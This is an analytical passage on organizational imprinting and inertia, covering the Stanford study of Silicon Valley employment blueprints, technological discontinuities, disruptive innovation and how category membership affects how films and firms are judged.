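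American college fraternities arose in three waves, and those from each wave kept the character of their period. The first wave followed the secularization of Northern liberal arts colleges in the 1840s, and the second began in the South in the late 1860s. The third came between 1900 and 1920, when Black, Catholic and Jewish students founded fraternities that emphasized opposition to discrimination.

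In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting as a process in which an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a brief sensitive period, when it is unusually open to outside influence, and then keeps those features even if its surroundings change a great deal. Structural inertia covers only the persistence of such features, while the concept of imprinting also covers where they come from. To show an imprint, a researcher has to measure founding conditions separately from present ones and find that the founding conditions still matter.

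### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

The best-known attempt to do this began in 1994, when James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton started studying young technology firms in Silicon Valley. According to *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton 2001), they identified 676 firms from commercial directories, wrote to 250 and enrolled 109, then added others over the next few years. Firms needed at least ten employees to take part. Nearly all were ten years old or younger, and the typical firm was about six.

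The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind." They asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present. The answers differed on three main dimensions:

- attachment, or what keeps employees at the firm, which could be a sense of belonging (the researchers called this "love"), interesting work, or money;
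- selection, or what the firm looks for in new employees, which could be skills for an immediate task, long-term potential, or fit with the culture;
- coordination and control, which could come from peers, professional norms, formal procedures, or direct oversight by the boss.

These options allow 36 combinations, but many answers fell into five of them, which the researchers called employment blueprints. The table shows how many firms started with each blueprint and how many still had it at the interview. The counts come from *Organizational Identities and the Hazard of Change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) and cover the 156 firms for which the researchers had both sets of answers.

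| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Firms at founding | Same type at interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| Any other combination | – | – | – | 70 | 48 |

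Founders seem to have borrowed these blueprints from institutions they knew, which is consistent with the second part of the definition of imprinting. The star blueprint resembles academic science, and 42% of the medical technology and research firms started with it or something close to it, compared with less than 2% of other firms. The commitment blueprint draws on the family and on the local legend of Hewlett-Packard.

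The engineering blueprint may be popular partly because of how the researchers classified answers. When a founder did not clearly favor one option, the researchers recorded interesting work, skills and peer control, which together make up the engineering blueprint. Two researchers classified each interview independently and agreed in most cases.

### How many firms kept their founder's blueprint?

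The table shows that 94 of 156 firms, or 60%, had the same type of blueprint at both times. But Hannan, Baron and colleagues also report that 49% of firms had changed. Their more detailed figures imply that 75 firms changed and 81 did not, so 13 firms count as unchanged in the table but as changed in the detailed figures.

The most likely explanation is that the last row of the table groups together 31 different combinations. A firm that began by offering money and hiring for potential, and later relied on love and hired for skills, would be in that row both times even though it had changed a great deal. In a smaller sample from the project, Baron and colleagues found eight firms that had moved from one nonstandard combination to another. If this explanation is right, the better estimate is that about half of the firms kept their founder's blueprint.

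Blueprints lasted longer when founders stayed in charge. In the smaller sample, about 60% of firms still run by a founder had kept all three dimensions unchanged, compared with less than a quarter of those run by another chief executive.

Firms that switched to one of the five blueprints most often chose bureaucracy. Eight firms had this blueprint at founding, and 26 had it at the interview. Of those 26, 21 had switched to it, including 12 that had begun with the engineering blueprint. Hannan told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB 2007) that bureaucratic and autocratic blueprints work better as a company grows, but that moving to them from a star or commitment blueprint is dangerous.

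*Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (Hannan, Burton and Baron 1996), an early paper on the project's first 100 firms, also found considerable change. It reports that founders' employment models and business strategies fitted together well at the start, but that the fit later deteriorated because the mix of employment models changed. This is some evidence against Hannan and Freeman's ranking of core features, in which forms of authority are harder to change than marketing strategy.

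Even so, a founder's blueprint could still shape a firm's administration after the firm had officially dropped it. In *Building the iron cage*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) studied how heavily firms relied on managers and administrators. The founder's original model predicted this reliance years later, but the current chief executive's model did not. For example, firms whose founders had favored bureaucracy ended up with more administration than firms founded on commitment.

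### Did firms that changed their blueprint fail more often?

Hannan, Baron and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001. Of the 171 that were independent at the start, 100 ceased to exist as independent companies, mostly through acquisitions or mergers, and many of these firms had been successful. The researchers counted 29 failures. Seven firms had closed, 11 had vanished without a trace, and 11 had been sold in what press reports and analysts treated as a failure. The researchers who judged these sales did not know the firms' blueprints.

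The main analysis covers 154 firms and 28 failures. It compares firms that had changed their blueprint, hired an outside chief executive, or done both with firms that had done neither. The ranges below are calculated from the published coefficients and test statistics, and the firm counts are from the slightly larger sample of 156.

| Change by the time of the interview | Firms | Multiplier on the hazard of failure | 95% range |
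|---|---|---|---|
| New blueprint only | 33 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 9.1 |
| Outside chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 | 1.0 to 9.4 |

Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the hazard of failure (the coefficient is 1.18, and the exponential of 1.18 is about 3.3). Across all firms, the hazard was about 4% a year. If changed and unchanged firms contributed equally to the data and were otherwise alike, the hazard would be about 2% a year for unchanged firms and 6% for changed ones. Over five years, 91% of the unchanged firms and about 74% of the changed firms would survive.

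Appointing an outsider as chief executive had no detectable effect. Daily and Dalton (1992) and Denis and Denis (1994) had also found no difference in financial performance between founder-run firms and others. But only 18 firms in the Stanford project had hired an outsider without changing their blueprint, and the range of estimates for them runs from a large harm to a large benefit. The evidence that changing the blueprint is dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more dangerous than replacing the chief executive.

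None of the 11 firms founded on the commitment blueprint failed, including the four that later abandoned it. This is weak evidence that the blueprint protected them, because with so few firms, there would be about an 11% chance of no failures even if each had the average risk for the sample. Firms founded on the other blueprints did not differ significantly in their risk of failure from those founded on the engineering blueprint.

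The Benton Institute's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy* cites an earlier paper by Baron and Hannan as finding that firms with bureaucratic personnel departments were nearly 40% less likely to fail than the norm. In the 2006 analysis, firms founded as bureaucracies had a similar estimated reduction in the risk of failure, 37% relative to engineering firms. But the analysis included only eight bureaucracies, so the data are also compatible with a much higher risk.

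### Going public and market value

Changing the blueprint had no significant effect on whether a firm went public. Firms founded on the commitment blueprint went public at about three times the rate of firms founded on the engineering blueprint.

Among the 42 firms that went public after joining the project, those that had changed only their blueprint grew in market value about 5% a month more slowly than similar firms that had changed neither blueprint nor chief executive. The gap was 3% for firms that had also hired an outsider as chief executive.

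Hannan, Baron and colleagues calculate that a 5% monthly gap would leave an unchanged firm worth about 5.8 times as much as one that changed after three years. That is probably too high, because it assumes that each month's gap carries over in full to the next. Their model implies that only about 98% of the gap carries over (measured in logarithms), which reduces the ratio to about 3.6. This is still a very large difference to infer from 42 firms during a stock market boom and crash.

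### Why did employees leave?

Baron and colleagues used staff turnover to study how a new blueprint might damage a firm. They had yearly figures for 101 firms between 1991 and 1995, and turnover averaged about 13% a year.

Turnover rose with the number of dimensions that had changed. In Baron and colleagues' simplest model, the predicted rate is 6.7% for a firm that changed nothing, 10.6% for one that changed one dimension, and 20.9% for one that changed all three. The difference between the first and last is about 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues report it as only 3.9 because their model predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between the two roots instead of squaring each root before subtracting. The effect remained after they adjusted for size, age, industry and other characteristics.

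The researchers considered whether long-serving employees were leaving because the firm was no longer the one they had joined, or recent recruits were leaving because the firm's reputation had misled them. The data fit the first explanation better. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was 5.1 points higher, even after the researchers adjusted for overall turnover.

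High turnover was in turn associated with slower revenue growth among the 54 firms with the necessary data. Once the analysis accounted for turnover, changing the blueprint had no significant separate effect on revenue. This suggests that a firm might avoid some of the damage by persuading experienced staff to stay.

Employee turnover was also higher at firms with new chief executives, but most of this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in blueprint. Employees may accept a new leader more easily than new terms of employment.

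### Identity as a definition of the core

Hannan, Baron and colleagues explain these results by an organization's identity, which is what members and outsiders understand it to be and expect of it. They count a feature as part of the core if changing it would violate those expectations. In their account, employment blueprints are part of the core because people choose an employer partly for how it treats and controls its staff.

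This definition differs from the cascade model, which measures a change by how many further adjustments it forces. A firm could start monitoring its programmers with little reorganization, but programmers who had joined because the firm trusted them might regard it as a different company. A new accounting system could force adjustments in every department without changing what anyone thinks the firm is.

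Identity may also explain why changing the blueprint seemed to reduce market value less when an outsider took over. Employees had made their unwritten bargain with the old leaders, so they may have felt more betrayed when those leaders broke it. Investors expect a new chief executive to change things and may be more suspicious when an existing one does so without an obvious reason. The difference between the two estimates is small, so this is only a possible explanation.

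The argument is also partly circular. Hannan, Baron and colleagues treat the harm from changing blueprints as evidence that blueprints are central to identity, so the same harm cannot confirm that changing identity is dangerous. To test that claim, researchers would need to ask employees and investors which features define the firm before it changes any of them.

### Recall, small numbers and hidden causes

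The founders were recalling intentions from years earlier and may have adjusted their memories to fit what the firm became. Baron and colleagues replied that, if so, the current chief executives' answers should have matched the firm's present administration better than the founders' answers did, but the founders' answers matched it better. Some founders also admitted that their original ideas had been naive. The survival analysis is further protected from this bias because it counts failures that happened after the interviews.

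The researchers did not know when each firm had changed its blueprint, so they could not test whether the added risk faded with time, as it did among Finnish newspapers. They also missed firms that had changed their blueprint and failed before the project could enroll them, which would tend to understate the risk.

The small number of failures is a more serious problem. The main model estimates 21 separate effects from 28 failures, while a common rule of thumb is to have about ten failures per effect. Hannan, Baron and colleagues also looked for content effects, in which particular changes improved performance, and found almost none. They argued that their sample was large enough because they had detected other differences between small groups of firms. But a sample large enough to detect a tripling of risk may easily be too small to detect a benefit of 20% or 30%.

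As in the studies of other industries, financial trouble may have caused both the changes and the failures. The Stanford GSB article reports that some firms tightened control under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Hannan told the school that changes in how employees are managed "are frequently made as a cost-cutting measure."

The researchers replied to this objection that they had found no significant predictors of a change of blueprint other than industry, revenue and age, which they had adjusted for. In the turnover study, the effect of a new blueprint also remained after they adjusted for layoffs, lawsuits, cash problems and changes of executive. However, they did not adjust for cash problems in the survival analysis. Revenue is a weak substitute, and they entered it as zero for the roughly one-third of monthly records where they could not find it.

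They also pointed out that changed firms had normal market values on their first day of trading and fell behind only later. If the change had reflected a visible weakness, investors should have priced it in from the start. That makes visible weakness a less likely explanation, but a hidden weakness that emerged gradually would produce the same pattern.

The results are good evidence that a change of blueprint predicted failure in these firms, but weaker evidence that the change itself tripled the risk.

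### Evidence from other places

In *Human Resource Management Practices in Irish High-Tech Start-Up Firms*, Keating and Olivares repeated part of the project in Ireland. They identified 196 young technology firms and completed interviews at 11. Eight of the 11 matched one of the five blueprints, and engineering was the most common.

The Irish firms were much more formal than the Californian ones, even though they were smaller. In the Irish sample, 91% of firms had written job descriptions, compared with 12% in the Stanford data. Keating and Olivares suggested that Irish employment law, early expansion abroad or the founders' previous jobs might explain the difference. All three would be examples of the environment having a lasting effect on a young firm. But Keating and Olivares studied the Irish firms about a decade after the Stanford study, so some of the difference may reflect changes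 in business practice.

Keating and Olivares did not test whether changing a blueprint affects survival, so the evidence for the tripled hazard still seems to come from a single group of Silicon Valley firms from the 1990s.

Later research on imprinting found that start-ups tend to adopt practices close to those of the firms their founders left, but that founders who left because they disagreed with their employer's strategy add more variety. Tilcsik (2014) applied imprinting to individual employees, whose working habits may reflect whether their employer had plentiful or scarce resources when they were hired. He argued that the same imprint can help in one environment and hurt in another. A founder's approach to control could likewise help for years and then become a handicap when the market changes.

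### Changing only how work is controlled

Engineering and bureaucracy both attach people through interesting work and select them for their skills, and differ only in their form of control. The 12 firms that moved from engineering to bureaucracy therefore come closest to showing what happens when a firm changes only its form of control.

Changing to a bureaucracy may be less disruptive than the overall results suggest. Baron and colleagues found somewhat higher turnover at 16 firms that had done so than at firms that had kept their blueprint, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Ten of the 16 had changed from the engineering blueprint and the rest from nonstandard combinations. The survival study gives no separate estimate for changes to bureaucracy.

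Suppose a software company has always relied on programmers to check one another's work, and now lets an AI system approve every change. This alters the control dimension. If the system also takes over the work that programmers found interesting, it weakens their attachment to the firm. The Stanford results would then predict more resignations, especially among experienced staff, who are best able to judge whether the system's decisions are sound. The firm could therefore lose much of its ability to exercise human control, even if it kept the formal right to overrule the system.

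In the Stanford interviews, control passed from one group of people to another, so the effect may be much larger or smaller when control passes to a machine. Imprinting also doesn't necessarily preserve human control. If founders build a firm around AI from the start, their employees will have joined on those terms, and putting people in charge later could be the disruptive change.

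## Why do established firms fail when new technology makes their skills obsolete?

A firm builds its routines around the technology it uses, so a new technology can turn dependable routines into a handicap. The firm may then fail because it stayed the same or changed too slowly, rather than because change disrupted it.

In *Environmental Jolts and Industry Revolutions*, Meyer, Brooks and Goes (1990) observed that ecologists had little to say about how sudden outside changes redefine which kinds of organization can survive. Meyer and his colleagues were studying 30 hospitals near San Francisco in the middle of such a change. In the six weeks before the first interviews, two of the hospitals merged, other organizations acquired three, and there were seven changes of chief executive. Researchers who study technology have examined such upheavals more closely.

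### Competence-enhancing and competence-destroying change

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson (1986) studied technological discontinuities, which are advances so large that no refinement of the older technology can compete with them. A discontinuity is competence-enhancing if it builds on skills that established firms have, and competence-destroying if it makes those skills obsolete. A larger aircraft, for example, lets an airline sell more seats with much the same crews and booking system. A maker of mechanical calculators, however, has little use for its skills once customers want electronic calculators.

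Tushman and Anderson studied airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they predicted that existing firms would leave the industry after both competence-enhancing changes, which build on existing skills, and competence-destroying changes, which make those skills obsolete. They expected many new firms to enter only after competence-destroying changes. The data supported their basic predictions. They also found that established firms generally introduced the competence-enhancing changes and new firms the competence-destroying ones.

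A wave of failures alone does not show that a technology has made the old firms' skills obsolete. The arrival of many new firms is better evidence. Tushman and Anderson found no competence-destroying change among airlines, so their evidence of it comes from only two industries.

The loss of old skills may also matter less than whether a firm can acquire the new ones. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two technological shifts in anticancer drug discovery. Established companies fell behind newcomers in research only where they could not acquire the new skills.

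### When familiar parts fit together in a new way

Henderson and Clark (1990) showed in *Architectural Innovation* that seemingly minor changes can also ruin an established firm. They distinguished between knowing how each part of a product works and knowing how the parts work together. An architectural innovation keeps the main idea behind each part but changes how the parts are linked.

For a maker of large ceiling fans, a portable fan is an architectural innovation. It still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but the motor sits in the room beside the blade, and the weight of the housing matters much more. Central air conditioning would be a radical innovation, because it needs compressors and refrigerants. The company would see at once that it lacked the skills for air conditioning, but it might think it already knew how to make a portable fan.

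Once an industry settles on a standard design, its engineers stop reconsidering how the parts fit together. Their knowledge of the connections between parts becomes part of the organization, in who talks to whom, what information people ignore, and which solutions they try first. The designers of a fan's controls might learn to ask about the motor's power but not its materials. Such habits save effort while the design is stable. After an architectural innovation, which changes how the parts fit together, the same people keep discussing the wrong things, and they may not notice until the product fails.

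In the 1970s, one carmaker's engineers used their normal methods to design an engine hood in a new, lighter steel. In tests, the hood resonated with the engine. The engineers realized that their methods had always worked with ordinary steel without anyone knowing quite why.

Henderson and Clark's main evidence came from photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They collected cost and sales data for every product developed between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. The industry went through four architectural innovations, and a new firm took the lead each time.

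| Type of machine | Leading firm's share of sales | Share of the previous type's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

A contact aligner holds a patterned mask against the wafer, which can damage the mask. A proximity aligner holds the two slightly apart, so the mechanism that sets the gap has to be very accurate. Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, when it began selling a machine that could also work in proximity mode. But it had only slightly modified its old gap mechanism, and customers rarely used the new mode.

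When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed their wafer-processing errors, because such errors had been the main cause of problems with its contact aligners. A Kasper team examined Canon's proximity aligner and dismissed it as a copy of Kasper's own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

GCA also dismissed its rival's machine as a copy at first. It later recognized the threat fully but still could not build a competitive machine. Its engineers worked in departments organized by component, and few were responsible for how the components interacted.

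Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation, so it may not be typical. They also acknowledged that other problems contributed, including Kasper's manufacturing difficulties and frequent changes of top management. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, a follow-up study by Henderson, established firms invested heavily in new technologies but got less out of them than newcomers did.

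### Is a late response always structural inertia?

An established firm may respond late to a new technology because it restructures slowly, because its existing customers don't want the new product, because its managers misjudge the market, or because the new product would displace its own sales. Only slow restructuring is structural inertia in the strict sense, because it limits how fast a firm can reorganize. In the other three cases, the firm might be able to reorganize in time but doesn't try.

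One way to tell a reluctant firm from an inert one is to ask what would happen if its leaders ordered it to commit fully to the new technology. A reluctant firm would catch up, but an inert one would still be late. GCA is a good example of an inert firm because it knew about the threat and failed anyway. Kasper is a less clear case because its engineers never understood what they needed to change.

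### Commitment to existing customers

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, studied disk drives because the industry changed quickly, just as geneticists study fruit flies because new generations arrive quickly. Early drives were 14 inches across and went mainly into mainframe computers. Makers then introduced 8-inch drives for minicomputers, 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, and 3.5-inch drives for desktop and portable computers.

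Smaller disk drives at first performed worse on the measures that mattered to established drive makers' best customers, so managers who listened to those customers kept investing in larger drives. In his 1993 history, *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, Christensen described how new firms sold the smaller drives in new markets, improved them rapidly and then took over the older markets. By then, most of the integrated companies that had founded the industry were gone.

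Suppose a new drive stores only a fifth of what mainframe customers need. If its capacity grows by 50% a year while their needs grow by 20%, the drive will meet those needs after about seven years. An established firm that waits until its customers ask for the new drive will then face rivals with seven years' experience of making it.

### Managers' beliefs

Polaroid, the instant-camera company, developed digital imaging technology early. But its senior managers believed the company should keep making its money from film rather than cameras, and digital cameras use no film. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, used the case to show that managers' beliefs about their business can determine where a company searches for new ideas and which capabilities it develops.

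This study covers a single company, chosen because it had trouble adapting, so it cannot show how often such beliefs cause failure. Hindsight may also make the managers' errors look more obvious than they were. The best-known example is Kodak. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) notes that most accounts blame the company's failure on inertia and claim that it underestimated the likelihood of technological change. As the title suggests, Vinokurova instead describes a company that spent a long time trying to renew itself.

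### Fear of displacing one's own products

Managers may understand a new technology and still have a financial reason to delay it. Suppose a new drive would earn an established firm $8 million a year but cut profit on its old drive by $5 million. The firm would gain only $3 million a year, while a newcomer would gain the full $8 million. If launching the drive costs the equivalent of $4 million a year for the established firm and $6 million for the newcomer, only the newcomer will launch it, even though its costs are higher.

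Economists call this loss of old sales cannibalization. It deters an established firm less when a competitor threatens those sales, because if the newcomer's drive would destroy the $5 million anyway, the firm loses nothing extra by launching first.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measures these incentives with a model of the disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998. The model estimates how readily buyers switched between old and new drives, how much the drives cost to make, and what launch costs best explain the firms' actual decisions. Igami then simulated what firms would have done if they had ignored cannibalization.

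Cannibalization explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers. Established firms also had substantially lower launch costs than newcomers, the opposite of what one would expect if slow restructuring were holding them back. In a 2013 version of the paper, Igami suggested that much of what researchers had called organizational inertia may be cannibalization.

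That conclusion depends on assuming that firms are forward-looking and form rational expectations about how the industry will develop. The model therefore excludes the mistaken beliefs that Tripsas and Gavetti describe. If managers hesitated because they misjudged the market, a researcher using the model would attribute their hesitation to something else.

### Do experienced firms miss new markets?

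King and Tucci (2002), in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, found that more experienced disk drive makers were more likely to enter new markets. Among all 174 companies that made hard disk drives between 1976 and 1995, a firm with one standard deviation more experience of making and selling drives had about 86% higher odds of entering the next market in a given year. This contradicts the prediction that the most experienced firms should be the least likely to enter because serving old customers makes them inert.

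They also estimated how much firms gained by entering the 5.25-inch market. Firms that entered would have sold about 87,000 drives on average, compared with 6,000 if they had stayed out. Firms that stayed out sold about 3,000 but could have sold 18,000 by entering. These estimates ignore the cost of entering, and each firm would have sold less if every firm had entered.

Entering one new market did not make a firm more likely to enter another, although it did among Finnish newspapers and American carmakers. King and Tucci suggested that new markets appeared too quickly in this industry for inertia to build up.

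These results are compatible with Igami's because King and Tucci compared established firms with one another, while Igami compared them with newcomers. Experienced established firms may enter a new market sooner than inexperienced ones, even if both enter later than newcomers. In Igami's data, only about half of established firms adopted the next generation of drives, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. But this simple comparison overstates the newcomers' advantage, because it leaves out start-ups that tried to make the new drive and failed.

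King and Tucci's results also don't rule out Christensen's explanation for the very largest firms, which were his main interest. But experience with older drives did not always cause even these firms to fail. Eight of the ten largest producers in 1995 had started with an earlier size of drive, five of them with the 14-inch drive.

Christensen extended his theory to many other industries. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested four elements of the theory by asking experts about 77 cases that Christensen and his coauthor Michael Raynor had used as examples.

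| Element of the theory | Cases where experts rejected it |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases (9%) fitted all four elements. This is a demanding standard, and the second element alone rules out all but 17 cases. But Christensen and Raynor selected the cases themselves, so it would be reasonable to expect a better fit.

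Law, rather than structure or belief, kept some established firms from responding. American law schools, for example, could lose their accreditation if they taught too many hours online. King and Baatartogtokh also described a warning by Christensen and a colleague that drive makers were making a familiar mistake by ignoring 1.8-inch drives. A marketing executive at Conner Peripherals publicly disagreed, and he was right.

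The theory of disruptive innovation describes one way that established firms can fail, but the evidence that it is the usual way is weak, and the theory's own examples fit it poorly. Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, maintained that people still widely misunderstood the theory's core concepts. That may be true, but it does not explain the poor fit.

### Assets that keep their value

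A new technology can make a firm's technical skills obsolete while leaving some of its other assets useful. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, a period with several radical changes in technology. Established firms often invested in the new machines but built inferior versions of them. Some survived anyway because of specialized complementary assets, which a firm needs to profit from a technology but which are not part of the technology itself.

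An established firm can survive longer if it owns something that stays valuable when the technology changes, such as a sales and service network or a library of typefaces. A printer who wants to keep using a particular typeface has a reason to stay with the company that owns it, even if a newcomer's machine is somewhat better. This gives the company time to catch up.

The protection disappears if the new technology makes the complementary assets obsolete instead. Cable and satellite television did this to the American broadcast networks in the 1970s and 1980s. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) argue that established firms tend to cooperate with one another after such a change, but they leave their propositions for other researchers to test.

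### Obsolescence with age

Firms can also become obsolete gradually. Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart (2000) studied the patents of semiconductor and biotechnology firms. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation*, older firms produced more patents than younger ones of the same size, but those patents relied more on the firms' own earlier work and on older areas of technology, and had less influence on what other firms did next.

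Older firms may become more productive and less relevant at the same time. Patents are an imperfect measure of this, since a firm can patent inventions it never sells. Semiconductors and biotechnology also change very fast, so older firms may lose relevance more slowly in other industries.

Le Mens and colleagues developed a theory of how a firm can become obsolete even if competition stays the same. In their model, the appeal of a firm's product depends on how well it fits customers' tastes and how well the firm delivers it. Delivery improves with experience, but the fit gets worse as tastes change and the aging firm adapts more slowly. The firm's share of customers' support is its product's appeal divided by the total appeal of all firms' products.

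In the invented example below, the firm's rivals have a constant total appeal of 450, and the firm needs a 9.5% share to cover its costs.

| Age of firm | Fit with tastes | Quality of delivery | Appeal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10.0% |
| 10 years | 90 | 80% | 72 | 13.8% |
| 30 years | 50 | 90% | 45 | 9.1% |

At 30 years, the firm is better at delivering its product than ever, but it now loses money and becomes more likely to fail as its reserves run down. Le Mens and colleagues tested a version of the model on American microbreweries and brewpubs and found obsolescence among the brewpubs.

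### When does reproducibility stop protecting a firm?

The same reproducible structure can protect a firm in stable times and cause it to fail when the technology shifts. Which effect matters more depends partly on how often shifts occur. Suppose that in a normal year 3% of highly reproducible firms and 6% of flexible ones fail. In a year with a technological shift, the failure rate rises by 60 percentage points for reproducible firms and 20 for flexible ones. With these figures, reproducible firms are safer on average only if shifts occur less often than about once every 13 years.

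Complementary assets can greatly change this balance. If a strong distribution network cuts the added risk to reproducible firms from 60 points to 30, these firms remain safer unless shifts occur more often than about once every three years.

Reproducibility does little harm if the new technology uses the firm's existing skills, or if the firm can replace one part of its product and keep the rest. It does the most harm when the new technology changes how the parts work together, because the firm's departments and habits are built around the way the old parts worked together. AI is probably a change of this kind in some industries but not others. A firm whose old business is already failing, like the California savings and loans, has less to lose by reorganizing.

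A long stable period also makes the next shift more destructive. If few new firms enter during that time, selection leaves mostly reproducible firms in the industry. Many of them would fail together when the shift came, and newcomers could more easily take their place.

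## What does an organization lose when it changes category?

A firm that masters a new technology can still lose customers who no longer understand what kind of firm it is. Organizational ecologists came to treat this loss as a separate danger of change. In 2005 Greta Hsu and Hannan wrote that their field was increasingly emphasizing identity as the basis for distinguishing kinds of organizations.

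### Identity as a default expectation

In *Foundations of a Theory of Social Forms* (2000), a working paper that became a journal article in 2002, Pólos, Hannan and Carroll proposed that an organization's identity is a set of constraints on what it may do, which they called social codes. A fixed list of features couldn't define identity, because organizations change many features and remain recognizably themselves. A code may allow many options or only one. For example, a Catholic school can charge any fee but must remain Catholic.

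A code applies to an organization by default if the organization's audience assumes that it obeys the code unless there is evidence to the contrary. For example, patients assume that their hospital employs qualified doctors without checking. If the audience sees that the organization has stopped obeying the code, its valuation of the organization drops suddenly. The drop may show up in a share price, or in members' judgment that the organization has betrayed its traditions.

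Breaking a code harms an organization even if it immediately satisfies another respectable one. Pólos and colleagues gave the example of an organization that leaves a long-standing tradition for a fashionable design. It lacks a recognized identity only for an instant, but the people who deal with it had been relying on its old identity.

Different audiences may apply different codes. The signed urinal that Marcel Duchamp exhibited won great renown in the art world, despite the common-sense objection that anyone could have done it. Likewise, a firm's investors could welcome a change that its employees regard as a broken promise.

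Like the identity account of employment blueprints, this theory is partly circular, because Pólos and colleagues infer a code's existence from the drop in valuation after an organization breaks it. Researchers can still find out which changes cause a drop and how large it is. Most of their evidence concerns products and sellers that belong to several categories at once.

### Recognition before comparison

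The sociologist Ezra Zuckerman gave the best-known account of how categories affect success in his 1999 article "The Categorical Imperative." Hsu (2006), in *Jacks of all trades and masters of none*, describes it as a two-stage process in which a producer must first get an audience's attention and then appeal to that audience more than rivals do. An offer that fits no familiar category is hard to compare with others, so people tend to ignore it before judging its quality.

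Suppose 80 of every 100 buyers consider a familiar product and a quarter of them choose it, so it makes 20 sales. Only 30 consider a better product that is hard to classify, and half of them choose it, so it makes 15 sales. Even if its maker improves it until 60% of those 30 choose it, it still makes only 18.

Zuckerman tested the account on American companies from 1985 to 1994. Stock analysts specialize by industry, so those who follow films might ignore a company that makes both chemicals and films. He found that a company's shares traded at a discount when the analysts who followed its industries did not cover it.

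This evidence has not held up well. *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) Categorical Imperative* reports a replication that used data Zuckerman shared and failed to reproduce two of the three sets of results. The replicators traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original and to differences between sets of analyst data. The results were also not robust when they tried a broad range of plausible assumptions and a later period. They concluded that a company has little reason to seek out specialist analysts to try to raise its share price.

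The failed replication weakens the case for a share discount, but the idea that people judge organizations by category has other support. In two survey experiments with a combined sample of 1,866, Thaler (2026), in *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy*, found that perceived fit with a category was the strongest and most consistent predictor of whether people judged an organization to be proper. Cues that authorities had authorized the organization or that others endorsed it were weaker predictors. But people may approve of an organization and still not buy from it.

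### Films in several genres

Hsu studied 949 films that opened in American cinemas between 2000 and 2003. She counted the genres that three film databases assigned to each film, an average of 2.9 per film, and compared the films' ratings. She adjusted for budget, stars, the number of opening screens and the genres themselves.

On a ten-point scale, critics' average rating was about 0.7 points lower for films with twice as many genres, and the average rating from users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDB) was about 0.4 points lower. But these films also attracted roughly a third more reviews from critics. The number of genres had no detectable effect on how many IMDB users rated a film or on its box-office revenue. Hsu attributes this difference to critics deciding which films to review before seeing them, while ordinary filmgoers hear from critics and friends first.

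To test whether confusion caused the lower ratings, Hsu measured how closely the databases agreed on each film's genres. For each pair of databases, she divided the number of genres that both listed by the number that either listed, then averaged the three results. Two databases listed *Zoolander* as comedy and the third listed it as comedy and crime, so its score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 = 2/3. Films with higher agreement got better ratings. Once Hsu included agreement in the analysis, the number of genres had no significant effect of its own.

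However, Hsu's measures of genre and agreement overlap. One database labeled the film *September 11* a drama, another a documentary and a third a war film, so Hsu's method counts it as having three genres even though each database gave it only one. Disagreement therefore automatically raises the number of genres, so it is not surprising that agreement accounts for much of the effect. The results show that critics and audiences like hard-to-classify films less, but they are weaker evidence that mixing genres makes a film hard to classify.

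Hsu, Hannan and Koçak (2009), in *Multiple category memberships in markets*, used a different measure of breadth to study 398 films from 2002 and 2003. They calculated the share of a film's genre labels that went to each genre, squared the shares, and subtracted their sum from one. A film in one genre scores 0, and a film split equally between two scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A score 0.5 higher was associated with a critics' rating about half a point lower. It was also associated with about 65% less box-office revenue after adjusting for the popularity of each genre, or 34% less without that adjustment.

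The two studies agree on ratings but not on revenue, although they cover overlapping years. The new measure also keeps a weakness of the old one, because it gives the same score to a film that each of three databases puts in a different genre and a film that all three put in the same three genres.

### Poor work or a confused audience?

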